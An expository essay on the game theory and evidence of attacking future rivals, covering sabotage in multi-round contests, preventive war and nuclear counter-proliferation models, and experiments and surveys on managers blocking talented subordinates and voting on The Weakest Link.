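With a prize of 36 and a cost of 1, x is 0.952 and y is 0.049. At this value of x, C is indifferent between attacking and not attacking. An attack costs C 1 and gains it 11 only if exactly one front-runner has attacked it, which happens one time in eleven. At this value of y, the front-runners are also indifferent. A's attack is worth about 8.4 when B does not attack, which is rare, and about 0.6 when B does. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is 1, the same as the cost of the attack.

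In the first round, sabotage sets C back by 1.9 steps on average and each front-runner by 0.05. C has only about a 0.4% chance of winning the prize, compared with 50% if it had reached the last round one step behind. A and B each have an expected payoff of about 16, and C has one of 0.04. Raising the cost of sabotage makes little difference. As the cost approaches 2, the highest that Gürtler and Münster's proof allows with this prize, each front-runner still attacks C 89% of the time.

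A and B would stand still if all three players had started level, but here they do not. A player who avoids the lead relies on a third player to help pull the leader back. With C out of the race, if either A or B stood still, that player would be a step behind the other and could expect to win nothing.

Being slightly behind is therefore an advantage only when the others have no time left to respond. C's position is worth 17 with one round to go, but almost nothing with two. C also draws attacks because it is close. In Amegashie and Runkel's elimination tournament, the favourite tried to remove the runner-up, while here the target is in last place. In both models, the target is the player who would reduce the attacker's payoff most in the final round, and the attack permanently removes that player from contention.

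The calculation leaves out revenge. Players in this model care only about the prize and their costs, so C stops attacking once it cannot win. But C could still decide the winner by pushing A or B back in the last round. It would do so if it were willing to give up 1 for revenge, and if only one of them had attacked it, C would know which one to punish. A and B would then each have one more reason to leave the attack on C to the other.

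### Other equilibria and a more general model

The model has several equilibria, because the last-round attacks can form different patterns. Gürtler and Münster prove that in another equilibrium, players who start level all work in the first round and nobody attacks. To see how this can be stable, suppose one player stood still and so entered the last round one step behind the other two. In the pattern described above, it would be in the best position. But it could also happen that C attacks A, A attacks B, and B attacks either A or C at random. B then expects 17, and A and C expect 8 each. If players expect this pattern, standing still yields 8 instead of 11, so everyone prefers to work.

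Gürtler and Münster consider this equilibrium less plausible. It requires a player to attack someone who is behind, which makes sense only if the player is fairly sure that the others will cancel the leader's advantage. They think the obvious target is the rival who is ahead. If players must attack rivals who are ahead, everyone working early on is no longer an equilibrium. Their view of what is plausible is a judgement about how people coordinate, which the mathematics does not settle.

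The result that nobody works in the first round depends on four assumptions, including that there is a single prize and that there are at least three players. In contests with several prizes, players may instead attack those near the bottom. These contests include schemes that dismiss the worst performers, which Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric, favoured. With only two players, both work and sabotage in both rounds, since neither has a choice of target.

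The other two assumptions are that players can see who is ahead and that nobody can get out of reach in the first round. If one round of work moved a player three steps forward, a player who worked while the others stood still would be certain to win, and the equilibrium in which everyone stands still would disappear. Players in this model avoid a small lead but would want a large one. Gürtler and Münster leave open what happens if getting out of reach is possible but takes a lot of effort.

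They do show that the result about early work also holds beyond the case of three players and whole steps. In a more general version, three or more players compete over two or more rounds and choose how much to work and how much to sabotage each rival. Both are costly, abilities can differ, and luck adds something to each player's output after the last round. This version assumes that no player ever gets too far ahead for the others to catch, and that in the last round every player works and attacks every rival at least a little.

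Under these conditions, sabotage in the last round evens out the players' chances, as in Münster's one-stage model. An early lead therefore does not improve a player's chance of winning. It does not save the player any work in the last round either, because total effort and total sabotage there do not depend on the earlier rounds. Any earlier effort or sabotage would be wasted, so everyone waits for the last round.

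In this version, an early lead is useless but not harmful, and players stay where they are to save effort. The three-player result is stronger, because players there avoid advancing although it takes no effort.

The general version also has no early sabotage. If the last round cancels every lead, it also cancels every early setback, so there is no point in attacking anyone sooner. Early attacks on the player behind appear only in the three-player model, where two pushes can put a rival out of contention. Gürtler and Münster could not extend that finding, because the mathematics becomes intractable once players can drop out. The finding rests on one example with a particular starting position, and they show that the equilibrium exists but not that it is the only one. Still, the example shows that early attacks in a contest of this kind are worthwhile only if the rival cannot recover before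 the end.

### Hiding ability

In these models everyone knows how able the others are, so a player can avoid attacks only by staying back. If ability is private, a strong player can also pretend to be weaker. Ishida analysed this in a model with two workers and two periods. Each worker is either able or ordinary, and only the worker knows which. In each period, a worker can either work, sabotage the other, or do nothing, and the employer pays a bonus to whichever worker seems to have done better. The workers see each other's productivity, but the employer sees only a noisy measure of it.

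This example uses invented numbers that fit Ishida's assumptions. Suppose an able worker produces 6 by working and 3 by doing nothing, while an ordinary worker produces 3 by working and 1 by doing nothing. Sabotage cancels the effect of the victim's work. An ordinary worker who faces an able one will trail 3 to 6 by working, or 1 to 3 by sabotaging. Luck is more likely to close a gap of 2 than a gap of 3, so sabotage gives the better chance of a bonus. Against another ordinary worker, working gives 3 to 3 and sabotage gives 1 to 1. The odds are the same, but sabotage takes more effort, so the ordinary worker prefers to work.

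An ordinary worker therefore has reason to attack only if it believes that its rival is able. An able worker can hide its ability by doing nothing in the first period, because it then produces 3, the same as an ordinary worker who tries. Ishida shows that if the cost of sabotage is neither very high nor very low, no bonus scheme can make both workers work in both periods. If both worked in the first period, their output would reveal their abilities, and an ordinary worker who learned that its rival was able would stop working.

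Ishida describes two ways for the employer to deal with this. A "fast track" pays a large bonus in the first period and a small one in the second. Able workers can reveal their ability early, because by the time their colleagues learn of it, the remaining bonus is too small to make sabotage worthwhile. The drawback is that ordinary workers give up in the second period. "Late selection" reverses the bonuses. Able workers do nothing in the first period, so they look ordinary, and work in the second, when most of the money is at stake. Ishida expects the fast track to suit industries that depend on a few talented people, such as software and fashion, and late selection those that need everyone to perform evenly, such as car manufacturing.

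Pretending to be ordinary works only if able workers are fairly rare, because a quiet first period won't change the mind of a worker who already thinks a colleague is probably able. Ishida also notes that an able worker with good prospects elsewhere might show their ability and then leave, which would undermine late selection.

Nobody commits sabotage under either scheme, because the employer has designed the bonuses to prevent it. The employer still loses output, though, because someone holds back effort. So players may have reason to fear attacks even when none occur. Able players may already be hiding their ability, or the prize may have gone to someone before an attack could benefit anyone.

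One experiment is a reason for caution about how often able people hold back. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had participants perform a real task in a series of tournaments, against either the same competitor each time or changing ones. Participants who kept the same competitor performed significantly worse. The drop came from participants of low ability, whereas Ishida's argument might lead one to expect it from able participants, who would have most to lose by revealing themselves to someone they would meet again. Participants of low ability also chose sabotage less often when the pairs stayed the same, although the effects on sabotage were mixed. The experiment did not test Ishida's model, and other motives could explain the result, including discouragement after repeated defeats.

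### Hiding the standings

An organiser who wants people to work early can also withhold the information that attackers need. In *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) argue that sabotage is an added deterrent to taking the lead, and that the organiser can remove it by concealing how everyone has done so far. They support the theory with an experiment.

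In the three-player model, hiding the positions after the first round gives every player good reason to work from the start. Suppose that the players start level and that each attacks a random rival in the last round because nobody knows the positions. If one player works in the first round while the other two stand still, its chance of winning is 5/8, calculated from the rules of the model. If the others could see its lead, its chance would be zero. When the positions are hidden and one player stands still while the others work, that player's chance falls from 1/3 to 1/8.

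Hiding the standings helps a player who pulls ahead during the contest. It would help C less, because C starts one step behind two front-runners, who know its position before the first round and can attack it immediately. Players still sabotage one another in the last round when the standings are hidden, but they can no longer choose targets based on the standings.

An organiser may also find it hard to keep interim results secret. Gürtler and Harbring studied organisers who cannot commit in advance to a feedback policy. In equilibrium, such an organiser reveals interim results if the contestants are close together, and laboratory experiments gave this prediction some support. But if contestants know that the organiser publishes only close results, they can infer from silence that someone is well ahead. A contestant that knows it performed poorly can then guess that the leader is someone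 else. With three players, it might still not know which rival to attack.

### Refusing to sabotage, and punishing those who do

Sabotage expected in a later round also affects earlier effort in Klunover's elimination tournament, where players who refuse to sabotage try harder in the first round because they have more to gain from the final. Their advantage can be very small. With equal numbers of saboteurs and players who refuse, the probability that one of those who refuse wins is 0.534 in the main example and 0.505 in a second example, where luck enters the matches differently. A single player who refuses to sabotage is also more likely to win than each of the three saboteurs he or she faces in the tournament.

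Winning more often does not make these players better off. In the main example, a saboteur's expected payoff from the whole tournament is about 3.8, compared with about 3.46 for a player who refuses. In the second example, the payoffs are 2.3 and 0.86. A player who refuses has to work harder in the first round to make up for its opponent's sabotage, and the extra effort outweighs the benefit of its better chance of winning. Klunover suggests that the model may help to explain why ethical behaviour has not died out. This explanation could work where success depends on who gets promoted, but less easily where it depends on what people gain after subtracting their effort.

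Punishment could make refusal more attractive. Klunover returned to the subject in *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (2023). In Gürtler and Münster's three-player model, an expected penalty affects a player's choices in the same way as a higher cost k. A cost above V/3, which is 12 in the example, stops all sabotage and gets everyone to work in both rounds. But a mild penalty may change little. Raising the cost from 1 to just under 2 reduces the chance that a given front-runner attacks C only from 95% to 89%.

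Penalising sabotage also requires finding out who was responsible. In the laboratory contests in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004), participants sabotaged less when the experimenters revealed the saboteur's identity. Identifying attackers therefore has the opposite effect from revealing who is ahead, which gives attackers a target.

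## Does it pay to attack before knowing who will be strong?

In nearly all the models so far, players know which rival will be the hardest to beat later. States seldom know this when a rival's rise is still uncertain. If they attack early, they may spend effort on a country that would never have become a threat. They can learn more by waiting, but by then an attack may take more effort and be less likely to work.

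Scholars of international relations call this choice preventive action, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. They distinguish it from pre-emption, a first strike against an enemy who seems about to attack. The main theories of preventive action mostly predict attacks shortly before a rival becomes strong. Attacking much earlier makes sense mainly if the attacker expects to lose its chance or to miss the warning signs.

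### A simple model of the choice

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A rival becomes dangerous with probability q. If it does and nobody stops it, the attacker suffers a loss of L. The attacker can attack once, either early or late:

- An early attack costs c and works with probability s1. The attacker pays for it even if the rival would have stayed harmless.
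- A late attack costs C and works with probability s2. The attacker makes it only if the danger turns out to be real.

Attacking early costs c + q(1 − s1)L on average, including the losses when the attack fails. Waiting costs q[C + (1 − s2)L]. If a late attack is worth making at all, which requires s2L to be larger than C, attacking early is better when

c < q[C + (s1 − s2)L].

Let c = 10, C = 20, s1 = 0.8, s2 = 0.5 and L = 100. The right-hand side is then 50q, so attacking early is better if q is above 0.2. At q = 0.1, the average total loss is 12 from attacking early and 7 from waiting. At q = 0.4, it is 18 from attacking early and 28 from waiting. An early attack can therefore be worthwhile even if the rival would probably not have become dangerous.

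If the victim or its allies retaliate after either kind of attack, and the attacker loses another 20 as a result, the total loss is 30 for an early attack and 40 for a late one. The threshold then rises to 30/70, or about 0.43. Retaliation makes waiting more attractive because an attacker who waits suffers it only if the danger proves real, while an early attacker always does.

The presence of other countries can raise the threshold further. If the attacker removes one rival early, another may have time to take its place. Other countries may also feel threatened by the same rival, so the attacker can hope that one of them will deal with it, which is the free-rider problem again. The table adds each of these possibilities to the example with retaliation.

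| Assumption | Attacking early is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| No retaliation | 0.20 |
| Retaliation costing 20 | 0.43 |
| Retaliation, and a 25% chance that another rival replaces one removed early | 0.60 |
| Retaliation, and a 50% chance that another country makes the late attack and bears its cost | 0.60 |
| All of these together | 1.00 |

In the last row, an early attack only breaks even when the danger is certain.

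When there are several possible rivals, the attacker also doesn't know which one to attack. Suppose that four countries each have a 15% chance of becoming dangerous, and that at most one of them will. The overall chance of danger is 60%, three times the original 20% threshold. But even without retaliation, attacking all four early leads to an average loss of 52, compared with 42 for waiting. Attacking just one isn't worthwhile either, because its own 15% chance is below the threshold.

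### Why a rising rival cannot promise restraint

The illustration takes the danger as given and leaves out negotiation. A rising state has good reason to offer a deal, because it does not want anyone to attack it while it is still weak. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that because war harms both sides, there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He says they fail to agree on one because the rising state has a commitment problem. Once it is stronger, it will want better terms, and nobody can hold it to its earlier promise.

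In Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. Each time, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war gets everything from then on. Both sides know the odds of winning now and in the future, and neither has hidden motives.

This example uses Fearon's formulas. Suppose that the states value each period at 90% of the one before, which makes the whole stream worth 10. War reduces each side's payoff by 2. The rising state would win a war 30% of the time now and 60% from the next period onward.

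If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, a war in the next period would bring it only 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so the rising state can then leave it with just 20% of everything, which is also worth 2. Even if the rising state gives up its whole share in the first period, the declining state gets only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by waiting, so it attacks. Both states would be better off with a permanent split that gave the rising state 40% and the declining state 60%. They would get 4 and 6, instead of the 1 and 5 they expect from war. But the rising state would abandon this split as soon as it became stronger.

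In general, the declining state attacks if

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Here p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, cB is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight states give to the next period (0.9 in the example). If the rising state's chance of winning went from 30% to only 35%, the declining state could expect slightly more from peace (5.05) than from war.

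In this model, the declining state fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, rather than a future invasion. It attacks even though it knows that its rival would prefer to avoid war. Fearon adds that the rising state may avoid an attack if it can hand over or limit some of the sources of its new strength. This is how he interprets the old diplomatic practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains.

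The First World War partly fits this explanation. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking anyone, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where its interests conflicted with Austria-Hungary's. Fearon thinks a Russian promise of restraint would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. But he doubts that this problem alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. He concludes that fear of Russia's growth made them more willing to risk war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that similar commitment problems would raise the risk of war before one state developed superintelligent AI.

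### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism underlies several explanations of war. A temporarily weak state must offer its stronger rival at least as much as the rival could get by fighting. If power is about to shift quickly, part of the offer must be promises about the future, which the state will have no reason to keep once it is strong.

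Suppose that war destroys a fraction d of whatever the states are dividing, and that the rising state's chance of winning increases by Δ from one period to the next. If the states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the rival's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points in one period to justify an early attack. If war would destroy half, no rise is large enough. In the first case, a single rise of 30 points would be enough, but three successive rises of 10 points would not, because the rising state can make up for each small step as it comes.

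These models also suggest that a declining state has no reason to attack long before a shift in power if it knows when the shift will come. In the numerical example above, suppose the shift were two periods away instead of one. If the states split the first period's value equally and fought in the second, the declining state would expect 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5, the same as from fighting at once, and the rising state would expect 1.4 instead of 1. If the declining state's share were slightly larger, both would gain by delaying the war until the last period before the shift.

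Powell gives a second reason to fight that does not depend on any future shift in power. Deterring a rival requires armed forces year after year, so a state may prefer to try once to remove the threat, if that costs less than guarding against it forever. In the illustration with retaliation, suppose waiting also requires spending 5 on extra defences. The threshold for attacking early then falls from 0.43 to 0.36.

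Fearon and Powell both treat war as final, with the winner taking everything, so an attack permanently solves the declining state's problem. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard account does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem. Their objection matters even more for sabotage, which may only delay a rival. If keeping the rival weak took three early attacks that cost 10 each, the threshold in the first illustration would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. Powell's formula does not apply directly to an attack that leaves the rival able to recover. Sabotage is therefore not necessarily worthwhile against smaller shifts in power, even though it usually destroys less than a war.

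The other strong assumption is that both sides know how much power will shift. In Fearon's example, a declining state that cares only about its average payoff still attacks when the rising state's 30-point gain is uncertain, as long as the probability of that gain is above about 19%. A 50% chance of a 30-point gain affects its decision as much as a certain gain of 15.

*Peaceful Uncertainty* goes further by letting states estimate future shifts from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems can still cause war, but that models in which states know the shifts in advance predict too much of it. A state that sees its rival gain strength this year does not know whether the gain will continue, and it can revise its estimate next year.

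### When the rival can hide its rise

A rival's strength can also depend on its own choices, such as whether to start a weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from such military investments rather than from economic growth that nobody can control. If other states can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and there is no war. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to finish a weapon before its rivals find out, and the rivals, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence of a weapons programme.

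A small game shows how this works, using the costs from the first illustration without retaliation. Suppose a finished programme is worth 10 to the rival and costs it 4 to attempt, and an early attack harms the rival equally whether or not it has a programme.

If the attacker can see the programme begin, it will attack immediately. The programme would then survive only 20% of the time, giving the rival an expected payoff of 0.2 × 10 − 4 = −2. The threat of attack is therefore enough to stop the rival from starting, so no attack takes place.

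Now suppose that the attacker notices the programme only in time for a late attack. The programme survives half of these attacks, so the rival is tempted to start one, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If the attacker were sure that the rival would start, it would attack early. But if the rival were sure of an early attack, it would not start, and the attack would be pointless. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, the rival starts a programme 20% of the time and the attacker attacks early a third of the time, so four out of five early attacks hit a country that has no programme.

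The rival starts a programme 20% of the time, which matches the threshold in the first illustration because the attacker must be indifferent between attacking and waiting. If retaliation raises the threshold to 43%, the rival starts a programme 43% of the time, and the share of early attacks that hit a country with no programme falls from 80% to 57%. Making attacks more harmful to the attacker therefore leads to fewer mistaken attacks but more hidden programmes.

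In Fearon's model, the states agree about the facts but fight because they cannot trust each other's future behaviour. In Debs and Monteiro's account, they fight because the attacker cannot see what its rival is doing. Better inspection would help with Debs and Monteiro's problem but do little about Fearon's. Even where it helps, inspection prevents war only if the rival can choose to hold back, because the threat of an attack cannot deter a rise that depends on luck or economic growth.

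### Waiting until a programme seems close to success

An attacker may also receive information gradually. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that tries to build nuclear weapons while another state watches. Without an agreement to stop the programme, the observer either waits to attack until success seems imminent or never attacks.

The programme must pass two stages, each of random length. The observer sometimes receives reliable news of which stage the programme has reached, and otherwise hears nothing. Everyone finds out immediately if the rival obtains a weapon.

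Until then, the observer has a reason to wait. The rival expects better terms once it has nuclear weapons, so it will accept worse ones for now to avoid a war. The observer loses this advantage if it attacks. Suppose, for example, that the observer would win a war 90% of the time now and 60% of the time once the rival had nuclear weapons. War would make each side lose 5% of the stakes in every later period, and states again value each period at 90% of the one before. Attacking a programme in its final stage is then worthwhile if its chance of finishing in the next period is above about 8%, as calculated from the formulas in the paper's appendix.

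An observer that would attack a programme it knew to be in the final stage tolerates the first stage and watches. Bas and Coe prove that it attacks either when it learns that the programme has reached the final stage or after long enough without news. In some cases, it won't attack without news, however long it waits.

How suspicious the observer becomes depends on which stage is harder. Suppose the programme has a 30% chance per period of passing the first stage and a 10% chance of passing the second. The observer puts the chance that the programme is in its final stage at 28% after one period without news, 77% after five and 94% after ten. But if the chance of passing the second stage is 60%, the estimate never rises above 29%. A programme that had reached such an easy final stage would probably have produced a weapon by now, so the lack of one suggests that the programme is still in the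 first stage.

An attack based on silence may be a mistake because the programme had made less progress than the observer feared. The rival can also finish both stages unexpectedly fast, before the observer thinks it needs to act. Bas and Coe therefore expect luck to explain much of why some cases end in war and others end with a new nuclear power.

Their data fit the prediction about timing, although attacks were rare at every stage. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of the paper, they examined 219 cases, using intelligence estimates of how close the programmes were to success. In peacetime, states attacked in about 6% of cases when they thought success was less than four years away, and in 1.9% when they thought it was further off. They were also more than fourteen times as likely to seriously consider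 an attack in the first group. These percentages imply no more than about thirteen attacks in total, so the difference is based on very few events.

Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. It helps the observer catch an advanced programme, but it also reveals when a programme has made little progress. The observer may then relax, which gives the rival more time to succeed unnoticed.

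The prospect of a later deal can also make an early settlement less likely. In a later paper on agreements to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach one either when a programme is rudimentary or when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early deal and continue its programme, even if it would eventually be willing to stop.

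### Waiting for information or acting before the chance is gone

The case for waiting draws on the economic theory of real options, which is about investments that a firm cannot undo. A firm that builds a factory now gives up the option to find out first whether anyone wants the product. This option is usually worth more when the future is more uncertain. An attack is also hard to undo, and an attacker that waits may learn that it does not need to attack.

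In the illustration, however, uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the state can learn more in the meantime. A state that thinks q is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, and cannot find out which, should act as if it were 0.3. At 0.3, without retaliation, the average loss is 16 from attacking early and 21 from waiting until the danger is plain. Now suppose that a short delay would bring an intelligence report revealing the true value. If q is 0.05, the state goes on waiting, with an average loss of 3.5. If q is 0.55, it attacks, with an average loss of 21. The overall average is 12.25, almost 4 less than from attacking immediately. The delay is worthwhile as long as it does not reduce an early attack's chance of success from 80% to below about 66%.

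The case for acting early depends on what the attacker would lose by waiting. Economists have found exceptions to the rule that uncertainty favours delay. Gutiérrez Arnaiz and Ruiz-Aliseda show that when a firm does not know when an unfavourable event will happen, greater risk need not delay investment or make the option to wait more valuable. A state that expects a rival's breakthrough but does not know when it will come is in a similar position. Competition can also weaken the case for waiting. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studies two firms that are racing for a patent and have reason to fear that the other will invest first. She finds two possible patterns of investment, so competition alone does not determine when to invest.

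In the illustration, the threshold depends on how well a late attack would work and on whether the attacker would notice the danger in time.

| Prospects for a late attack | Threshold without retaliation | Threshold with retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Works as often as an early attack | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Works 50% of the time | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Works 50% of the time, but the attacker notices the danger in time only half the time | 0.15 | 0.40 |
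| Impossible | 0.13 | 0.38 |

If a late attack would work as well as an early one, waiting is better unless the rival is quite likely to become dangerous. If the attacker would lose the chance to attack later, the probability of danger needed to justify an early attack is lower, but still above zero. With retaliation, even an attacker that will never get another chance should leave a rival alone if the probability that the rival will become dangerous is below 38%.

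These last figures depend heavily on the size of the feared loss. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold with retaliation would fall from 0.43 to 0.09 when a late attack works half the time, and from 0.38 to 0.04 when a late attack is impossible. But if a late attack works as well as an early one, the threshold stays at 0.75 however large the loss, because an attacker that will see the danger coming and can still stop it gains no protection by acting early. Catastrophic stakes justify attacking a rival that is unlikely to become dangerous only if waiting would make the catastrophe harder to prevent.

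Large stakes are more troubling when programmes are hidden. In the hidden-programme game, with a loss of 1,000 and retaliation, the rival would start a programme only 9% of the time. The attacker would still attack early a third of the time, and about 91% of those attacks would hit a country that was not building anything.

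## Do people and organisations attack future rivals?

The models assume that players predict who will be hardest to beat later and act on that prediction. To test this, a study has to show people harming someone who is not yet a competitor and rule out other motives, such as envy or dislike. Few studies do both. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which people decide whether to let a talented person into a position where that person could compete with them.

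### Managers who hold back talented subordinates

A promotion could turn a gifted subordinate into a rival of the manager. In *Top-Down Sabotage in Organizations*, Zaman (2022) ran an experiment to test whether managers would block such promotions. Participants did real work under tournament incentives, and some of them, acting as managers, decided whom to promote. Zaman found that managers sabotaged the promotions of productive subordinates for strategic reasons.

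The experiment also tested whether asking managers to justify their decisions would reduce sabotage. It significantly reduced sabotage when the subordinates differed greatly in ability, but when they were similar, sabotage was hard to detect even with monitoring. *Managerial Discretion in Promotion Tournaments*, a conference paper on the experiment, adds that managers choosing between similar subordinates gave professional reasons for their choices. A manager gains most by blocking someone much more able than the alternative, but that decision is also the hardest to defend. Having to give reasons should therefore prevent the most damaging cases but fail to prevent many of the smaller ones.

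Saboteurs also took credit for their victims' work. This brings an immediate benefit unrelated to future competition, so they may not have acted only to weaken future rivals.

According to Dubach, in *Your Manager Is Not the Problem*, Hashim Zaman and Karim Lakhani later ran an experiment in which participants chose a partner for a collaborative task. When pay depended only on their own performance, 90% chose the more talented candidate, compared with 60% when pay depended on outperforming the partner. Some participants said they had picked the weaker candidate to avoid competition, and others stole the rejected candidate's work.

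The incentive to avoid a strong rival therefore changed the choice of about three in ten participants. About six in ten still chose the more capable partner. Some of them may have felt it was wrong to reject the better candidate. Others may have thought a good partner was worth the extra competition, because the task was collaborative.

Kellogg Insight's *Why Bad Bosses Sabotage Their Teams* (2015) describes experiments in which Charleen Case and Jon Maner varied the threat to a leader's position. They made undergraduates believe they would lead a group in a verbal task and that one member was especially skilled. Some leaders had a secure position, while others learned that someone else could take over. The better the group did, the more prizes it would win, so undermining the skilled member would also hurt the leader.

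Leaders who wanted power and could lose their position were the most likely to undermine their group, mostly by isolating its most skilled member. In one experiment, they paired this member with someone they knew the member would not get along with. In another, they made the member work alone, although the researchers had told them that working closely together would improve the results. Dislike of talented people cannot easily explain the difference between these leaders and those whose position was secure, because the skilled member was equally skilled in both cases. Leaders who cared more about respect than power were less likely to behave this way.

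### What managers report

Zaman and Lakhani also surveyed 335 corporate executives. According to the Digital Data and Design Institute's *Understanding and Addressing Managerial Sabotage in Organizations*, about 30% had seen managers sabotage subordinates in their current organisation, and over 70% had seen it at some point in their careers. About 28% said they were victims in their current organisation. Dubach notes that only 5% admitted to doing it themselves.

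The rate of reported sabotage was 46.8% in firms that judged employees relative to one another and left the final decision to the manager, and 26.9% in firms that used relative evaluation without this discretion. This fits the theory, since discretion makes sabotage easier to commit and to hide. But nobody assigned firms to these systems at random, and people who lose a promotion under a manager's discretion may be quicker to suspect sabotage.

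The survey also raises doubts about the motive assumed in the contest models, where a player attacks to win the prize. About 21% of respondents named concerns about status as a major cause, roughly as many named both status and money, and only 3.3% named money alone. A manager concerned about status might attack a talented subordinate even when there is no later contest to win.

Managers can also block a promotion for the opposite reason, because they want to keep a good worker. Firms rely on managers to identify people for promotion but also reward them for their team's output, which suffers when a good worker leaves. *Talent Hoarding in Organizations* (2022) combines personnel records from a large manufacturing firm with surveys of its managers and workers. Seventy-five percent of managers reported talent hoarding. Dubach also cites research by Ingrid Hägele in which applications for internal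 promotion rose by 123% when managers temporarily rotated out of their teams.

Hoarding and sabotage can look the same to the subordinate. One way to tell them apart is to see how the manager reacts when the subordinate applies for a job in a distant department. A manager who fears a rival should be glad to see the person go, while one who wants to keep a productive worker should object. Counts of blocked promotions that include both will overstate how often managers attack future rivals.

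### Rivals who are behind but catching up

In the workplace experiments, the future rival was already known to be talented. In *Keeping (Future) Rivals Down*, Reh, Tröster and van Quaquebeke (2018) asked whether people also act against someone who is still behind them but improving faster, a situation closer to that of a challenger whose rise is uncertain.

In the first experiment, 90 people solved anagrams over five practice rounds. Each then saw invented graphs comparing their own results with those of two possible partners for a final round. Both partners had finished at rank 85, slightly behind the participant's 90, on a scale where 100 was best. One had been getting slightly worse and the other had improved rapidly. Half the participants could win a $1 bonus only by beating their partner, and the other half could win it only by passing a fixed score. Participants then rated how much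 they wanted to be matched with each person.

People who had to beat their partner were less willing to face the one who was improving, while those who only had to pass a fixed score showed no such preference. But the sample was small, and the difference between the groups was not significant at the 5% level.

Briker and Walter (2021), in *(How Much) Do Temporal Social Comparisons Matter?*, therefore registered their methods in advance, repeated the experiment with 574 people, and found the same pattern. Under competition, the rapid improver was less welcome, a moderate effect of 0.48 standard deviations. The difference between the competitive and non-competitive groups was also clear this time, at 0.41 standard deviations.

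This is good evidence that people extrapolate a rival's progress and respond before the rival has overtaken them, but weaker evidence that they will harm the rival. *(How Much) Do Temporal Social Comparisons Matter?* counts a low rating as undermining because participants knew that anyone they rejected would have to wait for another partner and miss the chance to win the bonus immediately. But a participant who only wanted an easier opponent would have given the same low rating. The final round was also due to start immediately, so participants had to project the trend only one step ahead.

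A second experiment, with 168 people, used a measure that involves harm more clearly. Each participant saw one partner's results and then said whether the researchers should refuse to invite that person again. Under competition, the odds of a more hostile answer were nearly eight times as high for an improving partner as for a declining one, and without competition they were about twice as high. These comparisons are calculated from the results in Reh's *A temporal perspective on social comparisons in organizations*.

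However, participants gained nothing from keeping the partner out of later experiments, so they may have acted out of envy rather than to win. The question was also framed as a way to detect cheats, and someone who suddenly gets much better at anagrams may look like one. Suspicion could explain the smaller effect without competition, but it does not readily explain why competition made the effect so much larger.

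Reh and colleagues also tested the idea with imagined workplace situations (376 people) and a two-wave survey about real co-workers (252 people). In both, people who expected a colleague to overtake them felt more envy and reported more undermining. The survey covers real workplaces but cannot establish cause, since someone who already dislikes a colleague may also see that colleague as a threat.

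### Who gets voted out of a quiz show?

The television quiz *The Weakest Link* lets players remove future opponents openly and without a direct penalty. Contestants answer questions to build a shared jackpot, and after each round they vote one person out. The last two play each other, and the winner takes the whole jackpot. A strong player therefore helps the others in the early rounds by adding to the jackpot, but would be harder to beat in the final.

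Février and Linnemer (2001), in *Strengths of the “Weakest Link”?*, recorded every answer and vote in the 36 shows broadcast in France in the summer of 2001. The average winner won about 29,000 francs (roughly €4,500). The table shows how often contestants voted out the player with the best score in the round just finished. The third column, calculated for comparison, shows how often they would have done so by choosing at random.

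| Round | Best player voted out (of 36) | Expected by chance | Worst player voted out (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 24 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.1 | 21 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 7.2 | 23 |
| 6 | 2 | 9.0 | 24 |
| 7 | 5 | 12.0 | 21 |

Contestants almost never removed the best player early. Even in round 7, the last opportunity to choose an opponent for the final, they did so five times, less than half as often as expected by chance. In two of those cases, all three players had scored equally well, so none was the best.

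American contestants behaved similarly. *Games and Discrimination* (Antonovics, Arcidiacono and Walsh, 2003) studied 28 weekly and 75 daily episodes. Contestants became less inclined to remove the weakest player as the game went on, but the strongest player was never more likely to be removed than the weakest.

One explanation is that removing a strong player would often have been a mistake. Levitt's *Testing Theories of Discrimination* assumes that the incentives reverse in the later rounds, making the strongest player the logical target. Antonovics and colleagues doubt this, because the two finalists still build up the jackpot together before they play each other. A contestant who would beat a weak finalist 60% of the time and a strong one 40% of the time would still gain by keeping the strong player if that made the jackpot more than 1.5 times as large. This is possible in the French version,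 which triples the money from the finalists' joint round.

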